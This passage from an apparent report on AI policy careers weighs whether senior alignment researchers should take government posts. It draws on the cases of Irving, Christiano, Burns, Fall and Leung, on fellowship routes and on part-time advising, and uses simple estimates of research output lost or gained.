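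Within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, voluntary safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) gives this as an example of technical reasoning that reached a policy decision. It illustrates an advantage of moving directly into a senior post, since someone who had to spend eight years working up to that post would have missed the summit. But it doesn't show that the task needed a researcher of his rank. Checking the technical details of an agreement is similar to drafting a rule, which a junior with good contacts might do well. The junior might have spotted the same problems, but officials would have been less likely to ask for a junior's help.

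When he joined, Irving expected to give up technical safety research. He thought most of the research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, which have better access to the most advanced models and far more computing power. He later called this "a bad take", because he found much more scope for independent research than he had expected. In his first year, he spent most of his time researching safety cases, structured arguments that an AI system is safe. He also co-wrote a 2025 paper that sketched a safety case based on debate. The theory section's assumption that a researcher in a policy post produces no research is therefore too pessimistic for a testing institute.

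His work became less focused over time. At first, about 80% of his technical advice was on safety cases and 20% was on everything else. By the end, 20% was on alignment and 80% was spread across most of AISI's research teams. These are shares of his advising, not of his working week, so they don't show how much research he gave up. But they suggest that a senior scientist who joins an institute to pursue one line of research may soon be advising mostly on other teams' work.

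His account warrants some caution. When he wrote that independent research matters more than he had thought, he was about to found an independent research organisation. Both of his essays encourage readers to apply to AISI. He writes that much of the institute's influence happens behind the scenes and assures readers that it is real. That may well be true, but people outside government can't check it.

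His arrival probably helped AISI to hire. When Hogarth and a colleague began recruiting in July 2023, a potential recruit told them they might find some good people but perhaps never someone like Irving. In the progress report that announced Irving's appointment, Hogarth invited researchers to apply if they wanted to work with Irving and the other research leaders. At the time, the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. A senior researcher's reputation can therefore influence other researchers as well as officials. Whether the field gained depends on how many recruits came from other alignment teams.

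A researcher in government can also increase how much research other people do. AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund for research outside the institute, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it. Suppose a year of an average researcher's work costs £200,000 and is worth 1 unit. The fund would then pay for 150 units of research, while a group leader who did no research for two years would lose 20. If she were responsible for about 13% of the fund's effect, she would have made up for her lost research.

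That estimate is generous to the fund, because some of the people it supported would have found money elsewhere, and a shortage of experienced researchers limits what extra money can buy. We also don't know how much of the credit belongs to Irving rather than to his team and the officials who approved the spending.

Irving left for family reasons and moved back to California, where he started a nonprofit called Sequent. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported its launch in June. It has since changed its name to Resolution and plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Several members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team joined him, so the institute lost them as well as its chief scientist. An institute that attracts staff through one person's reputation may lose some of them when that person leaves. In October 2026, the institute was inviting interest in research director posts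 and advertising for someone to lead an alignment workstream.

The move may also have reduced the supervision available to junior researchers. Irving recommends AISI to people early in their careers partly because experienced research leaders will mentor them. Resolution does not plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

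### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a now-standard technique for training a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mainly on theory, and launched the project that became METR, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

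In April 2024, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* and NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) both describe his duties as designing and running tests of advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security. He had already started an organisation that did this kind of work, so he probably spent less time learning the job than a theorist with no testing experience would have.

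Christiano held a high technical post below the director, remained at the institute after the change of president in January 2025, and later held the title of senior technical adviser. We assumed in the theory section that a senior researcher might be more likely than a newcomer to lose a post, because the most senior posts are often political. We can't estimate the odds from one case, but this one suggests that a senior scientist need not face much political risk if someone else runs the organisation.

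Little is public about what he achieved there. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, credits him with work on evaluating models and reducing security risks. But it wrote this when announcing his appointment to its board, and gives no examples. Governments usually keep tests with national security implications secret, so his most useful work might never become public. We can't conclude from the short public record that he achieved little.

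Irving and his co-founders at Resolution describe ARC, the organisation he left, as an excellent institution that is growing, so it survived its founder's move into government. That is consistent with colleagues doing some of the research he would have done, but we can't tell from it whether ARC would have made more progress if he had stayed.

In September 2026, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* refers to his government job in the past tense, but according to the foundation's announcement, he will continue as an adviser. He will take no part in government matters that involve OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

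These restrictions greatly reduce how much he can help the government. Running evaluations was the main task it gave him in 2024, and now he can give it general advice but can't help with tests. Senior AI safety researchers are likely to have ties to the few companies that build advanced models, and the more ties they have, the fewer government decisions they can take part in. A newcomer who has never worked for an AI company doesn't have this problem.

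Christiano's choice also shows that policy posts compete with other jobs besides research. Christiano writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there is a meaningful risk of people irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and that the industry is not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He thinks full automation of AI research could be several months to several years away. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (2026) that Christiano also called on developers to slow down when necessary and to share evidence about risks. If time is as short as he fears, a seat on a committee that oversees a leading company could be more useful than many government posts. Since he kept both roles, his decision doesn't show which he considers more useful.

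### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Burns to direct CAISI. At OpenAI, he had led a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is important for controlling AI systems more capable than people. He had been at Anthropic since December 2024 as a "member of technical staff", a title the company gives to both junior and senior staff.

Burns lost the job within days. Mitchell (2026) reports the department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Signal. Sources told Mitchell that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

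The press gave a different account. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal battle with the administration after telling the Pentagon it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In a letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna wrote that the administration ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

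The two accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started. They don't directly conflict on the reason, because the department gave none. The Anthropic explanation fits the timing, but it comes from press reports and a political opponent of the administration. Neither account mentions any objection to his research or technical judgment. A background at a leading AI company gives a researcher knowledge that a testing institute needs, but it can also end the researcher's appointment if the company comes into conflict with the government.

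How much research is lost in such a failure depends on how easily the researcher can go back to her old work. Suppose the group leader closes her group to take a director's post, loses the post after four days and needs six months to rebuild. She would lose 5 units of research and achieve nothing in government. If her employer had kept her job open, she would lose almost nothing.

Fall had a very different background. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, managed research for the Navy, worked in the White House science office and spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. He also had no links to Anthropic, yet he resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes no reason from Fall. A Commerce official told the outlet that Fall's appointment was always going to be temporary,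 although the department's April statement had simply called him the next director. Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House ousted him.

If the official is right, we can learn little from Fall's short stay about how risky the job was. But if Khanna's second description is right, experience of government didn't protect Fall either, and the director's post was unsafe for almost anyone.

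After Fall left, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering, became acting director of CAISI. The realistic alternative to a leading alignment researcher like Burns was therefore an experienced administrator, not a junior researcher. This matches the theory section's case in which the alternative is an official from outside alignment research. To justify the move, the group leader would have to achieve at least 10 units more than someone like Fall or Raman.

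She might well do better than the administrators at judging tests of AI models, where they had less experience. She might do worse at defending the institute's budget or independence, for which Fall's career was better preparation than hers.

### The US institute after October 2026

The value of a post can also change after someone accepts it. By November 2026, the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that it still had no permanent leader, although the Commerce Department had said in July that it expected to name one within weeks. The institute had also stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

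A researcher who wants to keep contributing to the field therefore has much less reason to choose a testing institute over a congressional office. Her work may still help officials, but other alignment researchers can't build on it.

Authority over AI testing also seems to be moving to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information, says the administration plans to move three senior officials there from the institute. Their names are not public. A Commerce official told The Information that two White House officials had been invited to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. The Associated Press spoke to critics who fear political interference with the institute's findings. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money.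 The move could give the three officials more influence but less freedom to report unwelcome results.

The most powerful AI posts in the US government have not gone to AI researchers. In October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's work on AI. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the financial markets regulator. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), the other members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and a senior Pentagon official. A researcher who wants to influence decisions at this level would probably have to advise one of these officials.

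Britain has kept the management of its institute more separate from its research. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November as AISI's directors, whereas Irving had been its chief scientist. This arrangement lets a leading researcher shape the technical work while someone else handles most of the politics. It may also help explain why Irving, unlike Burns, chose when to leave, though the two governments differed in many other ways.

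### Jade Leung

Leung reached a senior technical post without a record in alignment research. She worked on AI governance at Oxford and then at OpenAI, and had joined AISI by early 2024. She became its chief technology officer and later also advised the prime minister on AI. The advisory role gave her more direct access to the prime minister than any alignment researcher described here is known to have had.

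In September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would step back from both her full-time jobs for personal reasons. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as an adviser to a government AI taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. The AI minister credited her with helping to build AISI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and setting up "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government encourages data centre construction.

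Ministers rarely criticise an adviser in the press release about her departure, so this praise is weak evidence of how well she did. The list of achievements is more informative. Two of the three have little to do with AI safety, which fits the earlier point that senior officials have to spend much of their time on other things. An alignment researcher in the same job might also have spent much of her time on data centres, where her research experience would have helped little.

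Leung's career shows that someone with a governance background can help run a testing institute, and alignment lost little technical research when she moved. But AISI also employed Irving and other leading scientists, whose judgment she could rely on, so her case doesn't show that such an institute can do without researchers. She and Irving may have achieved more together than two people with similar backgrounds would have, but we can't separate their contributions.

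Both left full-time work after roughly two to three years, for personal or family reasons that had no obvious connection with how the work was going. A plan that needs one senior person to stay in government for a decade is therefore fragile, even without political trouble.

### The fellowship route

Irving, Christiano and Burns went straight into senior posts. Junior researchers usually enter through fellowships, and the published evidence on these covers where fellows work afterwards. Most stay in policy work, but only about a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government.

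We can use the TechCongress figure to estimate how much research the field gives up for each fellow who stays in government. If a third stay, the field gives up three potential researchers for each one who stays. Suppose all three would otherwise have become alignment researchers, each with an expected value of 1.45 units a year, and none returns to research. The field then loses 4.35 units a year, less than half of the 10 units lost when the group leader moves. The other two fellows may also do something useful in think tanks or industry.

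But the three fellows give up research for the rest of their careers, while a senior researcher may come back. Suppose the group leader spends two years at a testing institute and keeps half of her research output while she is there. She loses a total of 10 units, and the three fellows together lose more than that by the middle of their third year. But the fellows also provide many more years of policy work, and each year that a fellow spends in policy means only 1.45 units of lost research, compared with 5 for each of the group leader's two years.

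The fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) fall somewhere between these two routes. They place scientists and engineers, most of whom have doctorates, in Congress or federal agencies for a year. An alignment researcher who applies after her PhD has the advantages of a doctorate described in the theory section and can also judge a technical argument in her own area.

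Placement figures are a poor measure of influence because a former fellow who wrote an important law and one who answers routine letters count as equal successes. The cases of senior researchers include a few visible decisions but no denominator. To compare the two routes fairly, someone would have to follow a whole group of applicants for years, including those who narrowly missed a place, and ask officials which decisions the applicants had changed.

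### Advising without leaving research

Some scientists help governments for a few months, or for a few weeks each year. David Krueger, an assistant professor who works on AI safety, spent six months helping to set up the British institute, then returned to academia and advocacy. The institute announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but by the following February they had agreed on a looser collaboration, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. Rob Reich, a political scientist, became a senior adviser to the US institute while on public service leave from Stanford. Researchers on leave still have a university job if the government one ends. Academics who temporarily join the National Science Foundation also return to their universities afterwards.

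The best-known permanent arrangement is JASON, a group of mainly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, chiefly on defence. Members keep their university jobs and spend several weeks each summer studying technical questions for government agencies, often with access to secret information. A group leader who produces 10 units a year would lose about 1.2 units by giving six weeks to such work. She should therefore accept if she expects to achieve more than that by advising, which is a much lower bar than for a full-time post.

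Summer studies suit questions that officials can plan months ahead, such as how to test for a particular dangerous ability. They would not have helped with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, because officials needed an answer quickly. Outside advisers also depend on someone in government who wants their advice. In 2019, the Pentagon ended its long-standing contract with JASON, and the group continued only because the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons took over as its sponsor.

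Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science), has advised governments as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain. According to Hogarth, 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations took part in the early discussions, and AISI provided the staff who organised the work. This arrangement lets Bengio focus on the tasks that depend most on his standing, such as bringing experts together and persuading governments to trust the result, while other people can do much of the rest. He continued to lead research, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI systems.

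Few researchers could do the same. Governments invited Bengio because he was already famous, and a typical senior researcher who offered them one day a week might hear nothing back. Irving and Leung took on part-time advisory roles only after at least two years of full-time work, when officials already knew them. Researchers may find it easier to advise a government well from outside after working in it for a period.

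In the theory section's example of an important post, the group leader could also stay in research and spend one day a week advising the newcomer. Her research would fall from 10 units a year to 8. If he achieved 20 units without her help, the total would be 28 plus whatever her advice added, compared with 31 if she took the post herself, so her advice would have to add more than 3 units. In the earlier example of advisers, her help with technical judgment closed a third of the gap between them. The gap here is 10 units, so closing a third of it would add about 3.3 and make the total slightly higher than if she had moved.
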